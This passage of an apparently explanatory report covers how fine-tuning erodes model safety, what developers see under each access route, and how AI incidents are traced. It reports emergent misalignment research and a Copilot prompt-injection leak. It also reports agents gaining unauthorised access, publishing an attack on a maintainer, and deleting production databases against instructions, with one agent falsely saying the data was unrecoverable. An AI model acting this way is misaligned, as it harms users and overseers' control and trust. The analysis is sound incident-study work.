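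Some models are more prone to the effect than others. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models and found consistent misbehaviour in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They point out that the original experiment's 20% rate came from questions chosen for their striking answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. But large models seem prone to the effect. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment scores fell after insecure-code training in all four models tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B.

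Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models learned the coding task before they began to misbehave on other tasks. In five of the seven cases with misbehaviour, stopping the training early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, based on results from one Qwen model. Schreiber and Goldstein's later experiment deserves more weight because it covers many more models. However, whoever fine-tunes a model must test for misbehaviour during training to know when to stop.

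Such tests can also give misleading results. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined another remedy, mixing the insecure code with examples of helpful and honest answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 then looked fine under standard evaluation, whatever the proportions. But it misbehaved when a system prompt put it in a coding context, and it did so more often when the mixture had contained more insecure code. A software firm could therefore get a clean result on the standard questions and sell a coding assistant that misbehaves only when people use it to write code.

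### Hosted tuning, downloads and other changes

The hospital's supplier could fine-tune a model on the developer's servers without receiving the weights. Cloud resellers can offer the same service. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) reports that Amazon has done so for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

The host can inspect the fine-tuning examples, but that will not help much when they are harmless. It can also add its own safety examples or test the finished model. When Qi and colleagues added 250 to 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful answers fell from 31.8% to about 20–22%, still well above the 5.5% rate before fine-tuning.

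Anyone who modifies downloaded weights does all of this themselves, and the developer may never learn that the new model exists. Researchers are still working on safeguards that survive later training, but the Future of Life Institute found none in the released weights of GLM-4.6 or Qwen3-235B.

Several newer methods let modifiers limit or repair the damage. *SafeGene* (2026) describes a reusable add-on that restores safety behaviour after fine-tuning. Across five model families, the average success rate of attacks rose from 32.21% to 39.91% after task training and fell to 28.44% with the add-on, with no loss of accuracy. *RefusalGuard* protects refusals during fine-tuning but slightly reduces task performance. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for measuring and repairing such damage, is meant for whoever did the fine-tuning, as the party "best positioned to measure and repair the resulting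 drift". All of these methods depend on the modifier knowing that fine-tuning can damage safety, and Fraser and colleagues think that most well-intentioned developers of fine-tuned models don't know this.

Weights can also change without any new examples. Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which compressing models to two bits per weight made them easier to attack than milder compression did.

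Model merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged each of two chat models with the earlier version it was made from, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Scores on a test of toxic language got worse as the share of the earlier version grew, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The researchers argue that such a merge adds no new risk to the world because anyone could already download the earlier version. That may be true of deliberate misuse, but it doesn't help an application provider who merges two models for better writing and assumes that the result will avoid toxic language as well as the chat model does.

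### Derivatives without a family record

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced family trees many generations long, because people fine-tune models that others have already fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small models. Many public derivatives may have no users, but these counts also leave out every model that a company keeps on its own machines or on a developer's fine-tuning service, where commercial products are more likely to be.

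Many models are poorly documented. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models that found training data disclosed for 14%, information on bias for 18% and a licence for 32%. It can also be hard to establish which model another was derived from. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), human annotators had to look for a model's parent on its description page, in its code repository or in a research paper. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which mapped 143 models in the Qwen-2.5-7B family, needed a category for both original models and models whose ancestry was incomplete or unavailable.

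An incident report may therefore concern a different model from the one the developer tested for safety. Suppose the software firm had further trained someone else's medical derivative of a Llama model. If the hospital told Meta that Llama had left out an allergy, Meta could run the same record through its own copy, get a complete letter and reasonably conclude that there was nothing to report. Meta would need the firm's weights to reproduce the fault, and perhaps the medical derivative's weights to find out where it began.

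None of the experiments above involved an injured person. They make it plausible that a modified model could cause an incident that the original would not have caused, but they don't show how often that happens.

### Could developers test for this in advance?

Developers know that customers will fine-tune their models. Before release, a developer could train its model on a range of typical datasets, measure how much each one weakens its safety, and publish the results. Cao and colleagues' findings suggest that this would be informative, because training on general instructions weakened refusals far more reliably than training on exam questions did. EuroSafe AI, a research group, likewise reports that measurable features of a dataset correlate with the loss of safety. Even the broad misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues discovered may be partly predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*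 (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

The forecasts would still be rough. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. Cao and colleagues repeated each run three times, changing only those choices. Compliance with harmful requests differed between runs by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. For 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs weakened refusals by the researchers' measure and others did not. So even with a customer's exact data and settings, a developer could train a model that behaved noticeably differently from the customer's.

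The safety effects of fine-tuning also vary by language. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* tested harmless training data in nine languages and found that compliance with harmful requests rose fourfold in some settings, depending on the training and test languages. A developer also usually won't have the customer's data, especially if that data is a hospital's letters.

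Advance testing is worth requiring all the same, since it would let a developer warn modifiers that a model's refusals are fragile.

Most organisations that use AI probably never fine-tune a model. A system prompt and a document store cost less than fine-tuning, are easier to change, and are enough for many products. Fraser and colleagues call fine-tuning routine, and Betley and colleagues call narrow fine-tuning common in industry, but neither gives the share of organisations that do it, and there seems to be no reliable figure. If the share is small, altered weights can account for only a small part of the harm that developers miss, and most of it would have to come from the instructions, documents, tools and users around an unchanged model.

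But a count of organisations that fine-tune would understate how many people depend on altered models. In the invented case, one software firm does the training and could sell the result to hundreds of hospitals, which the count would miss because they have never fine-tuned a model themselves.

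## What a developer can see through each route of access

If a software firm sells its discharge assistant to hundreds of hospitals, the developer of the underlying model may receive thousands of patient records and draft letters every day, or nothing, depending on the access route and the contract. The terms described here are those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published by November 2026. Anthropic and then OpenAI had changed how they monitor business customers that summer.

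### The developer's own app

A developer sees most in its own app, where it runs the model, writes the system prompt and stores the conversation. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, consumer users of Claude can delete a chat at any time, and the company removes it from its systems within 30 days. If a user allows training on their chats, Anthropic may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years. When an automated classifier flags a chat as breaking the usage rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven.

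Anthropic also keeps for five years whatever users send through the thumbs-down button. The button lets an unhappy user report an incident directly to the developer, with the conversation attached. In another company's product, a similar button would normally send the complaint to that company instead.

### The API with retained logs

When another firm's product calls a model through the API, it sends the model's full input: the system prompt, any retrieved documents and the conversation so far. The developer therefore receives the parts of the patient's record that the assistant has selected, but not the screen the doctor sees or the letter the doctor finally signs.

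By default, OpenAI copies API traffic into abuse monitoring logs, which may include prompts, answers and the scores its classifiers gave them. It keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or someone needs protection from harm. It keeps fine-tuning data until the customer deletes it, so if the hospital's supplier had tuned its model on old discharge summaries using OpenAI's servers, OpenAI might still hold them. OpenAI does not log audio transcription, so it would have no log of a doctor's dictated notes.

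Google keeps prompts, context and answers from its Gemini API for 55 days. Automated systems scan the traffic for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, and staff may examine a project that keeps looking suspicious.

Anthropic's policy is less clear. It tells API customers in *How long do you store my organization's data?* that it deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, but in *API and data retention* it says that it doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. Both could be true if Anthropic doesn't count brief storage as retention, but a hospital would have to ask Anthropic whether last week's conversation still existed.

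Even with complete logs, the developer knows which customer sent a request but usually not which end user typed it. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance*, on preventing child sexual abuse material, encourages applications to attach a safety identifier for each end user, which helps OpenAI recognise repeated abuse by the same person.

### Zero data retention

Many businesses don't want a supplier to keep their data. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer processes the prompt, returns the answer and stores neither. OpenAI grants ZDR only to customers it has approved. Those customers are responsible for their users' conduct and for any moderation and reporting the law requires.

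Automated checks still run on each request under zero data retention. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the existing checks judge each interaction individually, so they can miss a danger that emerges over several. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them. Anthropic makes a broader exception and may keep any flagged conversation for up to two years.

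Anthropic narrowed ZDR further on 9 June 2026. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, customers who use its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, must let prompts and answers be stored for 30 days on every platform. Employees cannot read the conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

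OpenAI responded in August with a different design, Private Safety Processing (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, and an automated system looks for patterns across related conversations. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and its staff can't read flagged content unless the customer chooses to share it. However, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its rules and let staff read it, but retention of all other content stays the same.

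In September Anthropic announced a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and their own staff receive the flags. Until the arrangement is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for internal business applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

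In the hospital case, the customer in these contracts is probably the software firm. An alert about the discharge assistant would therefore go to that firm, which would have to pass it on before anyone on the ward knew.

For organisations that handle protected health information in the United States, Anthropic recommends an arrangement separate from zero retention. It relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and doesn't require immediate deletion. A developer could therefore hold a hospital's recent conversations under strict rules about who may open them.

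### Cloud resale

When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, that company may hold the logs, but it is hard to tell from the product's name whether it does. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the data processor, the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic is the processor in Microsoft Foundry and on Claude Platform on AWS, which also runs through Amazon's cloud. Google Cloud has one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages.

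Google logs a prompt to its own ordinary models on Google Cloud only if a classifier finds something suspicious, and may then keep it for up to 90 days. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. A large hospital group might well have such an agreement, and Google, as both developer and reseller, would then keep no abuse log for it.

According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, a customer who wants Google to keep no data must also turn off a cache that can hold data for up to 24 hours and avoid certain features. Google keeps the prompts from one such feature, which connects the model to Google Maps, for 30 days and may use them only for reliability work such as debugging.

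Google leaves prompt logging off by default when it resells other companies' models or hosts open-weight ones. The exceptions are models it designates as "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and Mythos and the recent GPT models. For these, Google records every prompt and answer and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model's developer run automated tools on them. Customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must also agree to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud, where Anthropic's tools can presumably examine it.

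### Downloaded weights

The developer of an open-weight model usually receives no traffic from it. Stein and colleagues point out that when an application provider rents servers to run the model, the host still receives and processes the usage data, although customers often expect the host not to look at it. If a hospital runs the model on its own machines, only the hospital has logs. Collecting such data at scale would mean approaching many small hosts.

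Matias and Zhang cite a University of Toronto demonstration from June 2026 that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The models' developers would have had no traffic to inspect, so Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole deployment supply chain.

The table compares the main routes, using the developers' and Google's published terms. Legal holds and some special features can change the periods.

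| Route | What remains | How long | Who holds it or may read it | Automated checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer app | Chats and feedback | Deleted chats up to 30 days; flagged chats up to 2 years; feedback 5 years | Anthropic | Classifiers flag breaches of usage rules |
| OpenAI API, default | Prompts, answers, classifier scores | Up to 30 days | OpenAI | Abuse monitoring |
| Claude API, default | Prompts and answers, at least briefly | Up to 30 days; flagged content up to 2 years | Anthropic | Classifiers flag breaches of usage rules |
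| Claude API, Fable and Mythos | Prompts and answers | 30 days; longer if flagged | Anthropic; approved reviewers if flagged | Review across many requests |
| Gemini API | Prompts, context, answers | 55 days | Google; staff if a project looks suspicious | Scans for prohibited content |
| OpenAI API with ZDR | Nothing, apart from suspected child abuse images | – | Staff may review those images | Each interaction separately |
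| Claude API with ZDR | Nothing, unless flagged | Flagged content up to 2 years | Anthropic | Safety classifiers |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Flagged prompts; none by default under a master agreement | Up to 90 days | Authorised Google staff | Safety classifiers |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud, managed by Google | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Google, with sharing to Anthropic | Tools of both companies |
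| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Fable and Mythos: prompts and answers. Other models: set by Amazon | Fable and Mythos: 30 days | Data stays in Amazon's cloud | Set by Amazon and Anthropic |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Fable and Mythos: prompts and answers | 30 days | Anthropic is the processor | Review across many requests |
| Open weights on a private machine | Whatever the operator logs | Operator decides | Operator | None by the developer |

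### What full logs leave out

Suppose the developer has a complete log of the conversation behind the missing allergy. If the retrieved text mentions penicillin and the draft doesn't, a program could find the omission by comparing the two. But if the assistant's search skipped the page that lists the allergy, the draft accurately summarizes an incomplete record, and the log contains no visible mistake. The developer would need the hospital's full record to know that something was wrong.

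The log also ends too early to show what happens to the patient. The ward doctor may add the allergy by hand before signing the letter, in a program that sends nothing back to the model. A correct answer in the log also doesn't mean that the user acted on it, as the medical study by Bean and colleagues showed. A family doctor in a different organisation prescribes the penicillin later still. If that happens six weeks after the discharge, a log kept for 30 days will already have been deleted, because nothing in the conversation would have led a classifier to flag it for longer storage.

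Stein and colleagues group the missing information by who usually has it. Model hosts know how much customers use a model and in which sectors. Application providers know how people use the product. Information about harm comes from other sources, such as incident reports, surveys of affected people, or statistics on employment and income. Stein and colleagues argue that governments should link all three kinds of information, because companies have little incentive to do it themselves.

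The monitoring described in the companies' terms is also designed to detect abuse. OpenAI calls its records abuse monitoring logs, and the classifiers search for forbidden content and malicious customers. If a doctor asks for a discharge letter and the model leaves out a line, neither the request nor the letter breaks a rule. For ordinary Gemini models on its cloud, Google may log flagged prompts "solely" to examine whether a customer has broken its policies. A developer that wanted to search business customers' logs for medical omissions might first have to change its contracts.

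Developers can overlook serious events, even with every opportunity to see them, until they know what to look for. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Matias and Zhang report that developers then quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

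### Faults that people noticed first

Sidhu and colleagues' figure of 38.3% for incidents reported by people comes from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incident records from June 2020 to February 2024, including records from the Azure service that sells OpenAI's models. People reported only 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. "People" includes engineers as well as customers, so some of those reports came from inside the company.

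The researchers sorted a smaller set of severe incidents, all faults in the service, by their main symptom. In 49.8% of them, the service performed poorly, for example by being slow or unavailable. In 35.7%, models or other resources failed to deploy. In the remaining 14.5%, which the researchers call invalid inference, the service ran normally but returned something it shouldn't have. Most of these were low-quality answers, but 3.8% of all the severe incidents involved broken content filters, which let harmful material through or blocked legitimate requests.

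Chen and colleagues partly blame immature monitoring. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of cloud service. The monitors also raised more false alarms, 11.0% compared with 3.8% for other services. Microsoft has had almost three years to improve the monitors since the data ended, so the overall share of incidents that people report may well have fallen.

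A missing allergy would be more like an invalid answer than a slow server. Chen and colleagues note that users often identify invalid answers, which makes sense because recognizing a missing allergy can require medical knowledge that measuring a response time doesn't. Their percentages include only recorded faults, so they leave out wrong answers that neither a monitor nor a person noticed. The study is good evidence that a well-equipped host needs people to report some failures, but it can't show what share of harmful answers a host misses.

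### The accountability horizon

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of how far along a supply chain any one party can see. The software firm knows its customers but may not know the family doctors who read their letters, and the hospital knows the patient but may not know which model drafted the summary. Each party may be diligent about what it can see and still not know that the others have the information it lacks.

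*Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias from system prompts, describes how each organisation in the supply chain can add its own instructions to a model and see only those it added. An organisation that hosts the model is partly an exception, because it must receive the full text before the model can answer, though it may delete that text at once. A ward doctor using the model cannot read the instructions added by either the developer or the software firm.

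Developers miss some risks because companies keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. More openness would not reveal every risk, because some arise from the combination of several companies' technology and appear only when the product is used. Sidhu and colleagues add that when effects are diffuse, neither the provider nor the deployer may be able to detect the incident, so detection depends on affected people speaking up.

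Agents can act well beyond what a supplier can see. In February 2026, an autonomous AI agent published an attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. The maintainer did not have to be a customer of any company involved to be affected.

How much a developer can learn about such an event depends on the route of access. Through an API with retained logs, it could have the agent's instructions, the draft and perhaps the command that put it online, because an agent normally sends the results of its actions back to the model before choosing the next step. Agent logs therefore record more of the consequences than chatbot logs do, but they wouldn't establish whether the accusations were true or how they affected the person accused. A request to write a critical post about a software project might also look ordinary out of context.

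With zero data retention (ZDR), automated checks would be able to flag each request only before its text was deleted. An operator can also switch an agent between several companies' models, so that each developer sees only part of the agent's activity, or run downloaded weights, so that the developer sees none of it. Even a developer that recognised a problem might know only an account name, which is why Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose ways to link an agent's actions to a person or company.

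### What a developer sees that a hospital cannot

The short time horizon also limits deployers, but developers have an advantage because they can compare thousands of customers. Suppose the assistant omits an allergy from one letter in 5,000 and that a hospital produces 10,000 letters a year. The hospital gets two bad letters, months apart, and may blame each on a hurried doctor. Together, 300 such hospitals would get 600 bad letters a year, or about 50 a month. A developer with 30 days of logs and a program that compared letters with records could recognise the fault long before any single hospital did.

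The advantage is greater for deliberate misuse. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. Each attempt may look harmless or fail. Anthropic also says that some attackers use credentials stolen from business customers. The customer may not realise that someone else is using its account, but the developer can notice that the traffic has changed. Anthropic made these arguments while defending an unpopular retention rule, but OpenAI, which was defending the opposite policy, agrees that some of the most serious risks are visible only across several interactions.

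Developers can look for patterns without having staff read every conversation. Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024, uses Claude to summarise conversations with the private details removed, then groups similar summaries and labels each group. Analysts see the groups and their sizes. Anthropic has since used the method for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. A group labelled "discharge summaries with missing medication details" would alert the developer to that fault even if nobody had thought to look for it.

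The same privacy precautions make the method poor at detecting rare harm. Clio leaves out groups that are too small, so a fault that occurred a few times could be missing from the results even if it once put a patient in intensive care. Clio also depends on a model's summary of the conversation, and a model that failed to detect the missing allergy when it wrote the letter may fail again when it writes the summary. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names or combining data doesn't always protect people either, since attackers have recovered sensitive information from such data.

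Contracts also limit usage analysis. Anthropic may anonymise a business customer's data for research or statistics only if the contract allows it, and a zero data retention (ZDR) contract leaves no conversations to analyse later. Usage analysis is therefore easiest in the developer's own app, where the developer can already see the most.

The new monitoring systems allow automated checks across conversations that ZDR would previously have erased. But they may make it harder for the developer to compare one customer's conversations with another's, because the logs now sit in each customer's own storage. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains in its announcement how it would make such comparisons. The monitor could still connect the bad letters if the software firm sends all its hospitals' traffic through one account and the monitor has been set up to look for missing allergies as well as cyberattacks.

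*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's private infrastructure team, lists incidents and appeals among the unsolved challenges in designing these systems. Under Private Safety Processing, an OpenAI employee who receives a severe alert can see that something may have gone wrong at a particular customer, but has to ask that customer what it was.

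## How an incident is traced to its cause and who can fix it

Suppose the software firm uses an OpenAI model and tells OpenAI, when asked, that a patient had an allergic reaction after a discharge letter left out the penicillin allergy. Everyone involved will want to know whose fault it was, a question that can mean three things.

A party contributes to a harm if acting differently would have prevented it or made it less likely. By this test, the model developer, the software firm and the doctor who signed the letter may all have contributed. A party is responsible if it failed to do something that the law, a contract or ordinary care required, so one contributor may deserve most of the blame and another none. A party may be able to prevent the next case even if it was not responsible for this one. The software firm could add a few lines of ordinary code that copy the allergy list from the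 record into every letter. This would work even if nobody found out why the model left the allergy out, and even if a court held the doctor responsible.

### What an investigator looks for

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) presents a framework that borrows from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a crew's mistake to the conditions and company practices behind it. The framework is meant for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and databases, but most of it also applies to an assistant that only writes drafts. It sorts the causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

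System factors are choices in training and design that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that assembles the model's input and passes its output to tools. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because of a change to its system prompt.

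Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available in a particular use. A request may be vague, a web page may contain false information, or an agent may have more access than its task needs.

Cognitive errors are visible failures in what the system does with its input. The hospital's assistant might overlook the allergy in the record (observation), treat it as irrelevant to the family doctor (understanding), drop it to save space (decision-making), or plan to include it and then leave it out of the final text (action execution). Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels don't imply a human-like mind. The errors arise from system and contextual factors, so an investigator who finds one still has to find out what caused it.

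Public information often isn't enough to tell the errors apart. In 2025, security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could establish from the public advisories that Copilot's scaffolding had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had confused the hidden instructions with the user's own or had distinguished them and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need Copilot's activity logs and the model's reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

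The table applies their list of records to the missing allergy.

| Possible cause | Records that would help | Who probably has them |
|---|---|---|
| Original training (system) | Training data and methods, test results, a change log for each version | Model developer |
| Fine-tuning (system) | The old discharge summaries, training settings, altered weights | Software firm; also the developer if it hosted the training |
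| System prompt and scaffolding (system) | Prompt text, code, inputs and outputs of each component | Software firm |
| The doctor's request (contextual) | The request as typed | Software firm; the developer if it keeps logs |
| The record search (contextual) | Version, permissions, errors, pages returned | Software firm and hospital |
| The patient's record (contextual) | The full record as it stood that day | Hospital |
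| Cognitive error | Reasoning trace, draft letter, timestamps | Developer or software firm |

Sidhu and colleagues would add organisational records, such as changes made after launch, documented safeguards and how staff escalate problems. Companies delete logs on a schedule, so Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation begins. They also recommend a longer initial period where incidents would be more likely or more severe. Hospitals seem a clear example of where the longer period would apply.

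People outside these organisations usually have none of this. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) therefore had experts infer likely technical causes from the public reports in the AI Incident Database. Their system marks each cause as "known" or "potential".

### A swap test for the missing allergy

An investigator who has all the parts can change one at a time and repeat the task. Each version has to be run many times, because a language model's output is partly random. For example, the firm might run the same patient's record through the original assistant 1,000 times and get 40 letters that leave out the allergy.

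The firm then keeps the rest of the application and swaps in another developer's model. If the omissions stop, something about the old model contributed, though not necessarily anything its developer did, because the swap also removed the firm's fine-tuning. Comparing the old model with and without that fine-tuning is more informative. If the model writes complete letters without it, the fine-tuning contributed. If every model leaves out the allergy, the prompt or the search is a more likely cause, although different models can share a weakness.

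Next, the firm keeps the fine-tuned model and changes other parts of the application. It might delete an instruction to keep letters to one page, or replace the passages the search selected with the full record. If using the full record fixes the error, the search had probably missed the page with the allergy.

This method can fail when causes interact. Suppose the old model drops allergies only when the prompt limits it to one page. Replacing the model cuts the omissions from 40 to 1, and so does removing the limit. The firm can show that 39 of the 40 omissions depended on the model, and the model's developer can show that 39 depended on the firm's prompt. Both are right, but their shares add up to 78 omissions out of 40, so the test can't be used to divide the blame by percentages. It does show that either change alone would prevent nearly all the omissions.

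When an incident has two independent causes, testing one fix at a time can make a faulty component look sound. Suppose the search misses the allergy page and the fine-tuned model also tends to drop allergies. Repairing only the search still leaves many letters incomplete. Replacing only the model leaves all of them incomplete, because the new model still doesn't receive the allergy page, and someone who tried only that fix would wrongly conclude that the old model was sound.

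To find the cause in such cases, the investigator has to test the parts in combination. Two versions each of the model, the fine-tuning, the prompt and the search make 16 combinations, so testing each on 1,000 letters takes 16,000 letters. Rare faults require larger samples. If the assistant left out an allergy once in 5,000 letters, a tester would need about 15,000 letters in a row without an omission to conclude with 95% confidence that a change had lowered the rate.

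Even a company that controls every part of a system can struggle to trace an incident to its cause. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation for the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025: several changes to training had each looked beneficial, but in combination they may have made the model flatter users.

In the hospital case, nobody controls every part of the system. The model developer has the original model and its training records but probably not the firm's search software or the hospital's records. The firm can change the prompt, the search and the model, but it can't retrain the original. The hospital can check a letter against the full record but can't change the model. Reproducing the incident also requires the same model version and settings, which may have changed since. In April 2026, for example, Replit moved one mode of its coding agent to Claude Opus 4.7 and automatically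 sent users' requests to the new model (Replit, 2026).

Sometimes it is unclear which model was running. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that an Anthropic safety mechanism had switched the user to Opus 4.8 before the deletion, and that the switch may have contributed to it. Investigators who ran a swap test starting from the model the user had selected would have used the wrong baseline.

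An outside investigator with the power to demand records could combine those held by the model developer, the firm and the hospital. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, along with rules on what data frontier developers must preserve. Those rules would cover the model developer's records, but preserving the firm's prompt and the hospital's patient record would require separate rules.

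### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software from users' descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records on executives and nearly as many company profiles, according to SaaStr.

The agent had direct access to that database because Replit used it for both development and the live app. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. Nothing in Replit's system enforced the freeze or the warnings, which were only text in a conversation. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it himself.

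Lemkin also made the deletion public on X on 18 July. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that it should "never be possible" and offered him a refund, according to SFist (2025). Within days Replit announced separate databases for development and live use. Existing users would get the separation automatically, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Replit also improved its restore tools, gave the agent access to their documentation and began work on a mode for planning with the agent without risk to the code. SaaStr accepted part of the blame, for never imagining that there was only one database, and pointed out that the changes still didn't enforce a code freeze.

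The model hardly comes up in this story. It was probably Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, because Replit (2025) had moved its agent to that model in May. Anthropic's undated customer story *Replit democratizes software development with Claude on Google Cloud's Vertex AI* describes Replit as running Claude through Google's cloud, so four companies may have been involved in the incident. The summary in *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, names Replit but no model. The entry also describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin had recovered the data.

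Another model might have obeyed the code freeze. But if the development and production databases had been separate and the agent had access only to development, it could have destroyed only test data, even if it ignored every instruction. Replit could make that change without knowing why the model had issued the destructive command.

Replit is also well placed to investigate the next such event. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the service now saves project snapshots that include the files, the conversation with the agent and the connected databases. Those are most of the parts a swap test would need, apart from the model.

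### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 it was running a coding agent, Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, in a test version of that software. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting some stored data. In an unrelated file it found an API token, a string of characters that gives a program access to a service. It used the token to tell Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and the backups disappeared with it, all within nine seconds.

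Nobody had given the agent that token for the task. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the company had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. By his account, Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's project rules both contained instructions for the agent to avoid destructive actions.

The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to pick up their rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Crane had reported the deletion on X within ten minutes, addressing Railway's chief executive by name, and later published a long account. Railway recovered the data a few days later.

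In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out at once. Railway extended the delay to the API and now also postpones the deletion of backups. It promised to reconsider how customers create tokens. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the process didn't make the right choice obvious, while Crane insists that customers couldn't limit a token's powers at all. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it wrote *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), just after the recovery.

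Ezell and colleagues would call the token, which gave far more access than the task required, a contextual factor. The agent also seems to have made an error of understanding by treating a volume that served the live business as part of the test version. No guardrail in Cursor's scaffolding stopped the command. Different companies held the evidence. Railway could see an authenticated request that looked like one from any other program, but not the task that led to it. PocketOS had the file containing the token, and Cursor, the application provider, knew its own system prompt and code.

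When Crane asked the agent why it had done it, the agent replied that it had guessed and broken all its rules. Live Science cautions against treating this reply as an explanation, since a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation. A reasoning trace from before the deletion would be better evidence, but Ezell and colleagues note that even a trace may not match how a model arrived at its action.

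Public databases record the parties to an incident differently. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) names both Cursor and Anthropic's model, while the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page lists Cursor as a developer in the same case. The number of incidents per developer depends on whether "developer" means the maker of the product or of the model.

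Crane concluded that Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups had all failed, but he put off the question of whether the model was responsible. Railway's delay would protect its customers whether or not the model was at fault, and also if a tired employee typed the same command.

### Can only deployers fix some harms?

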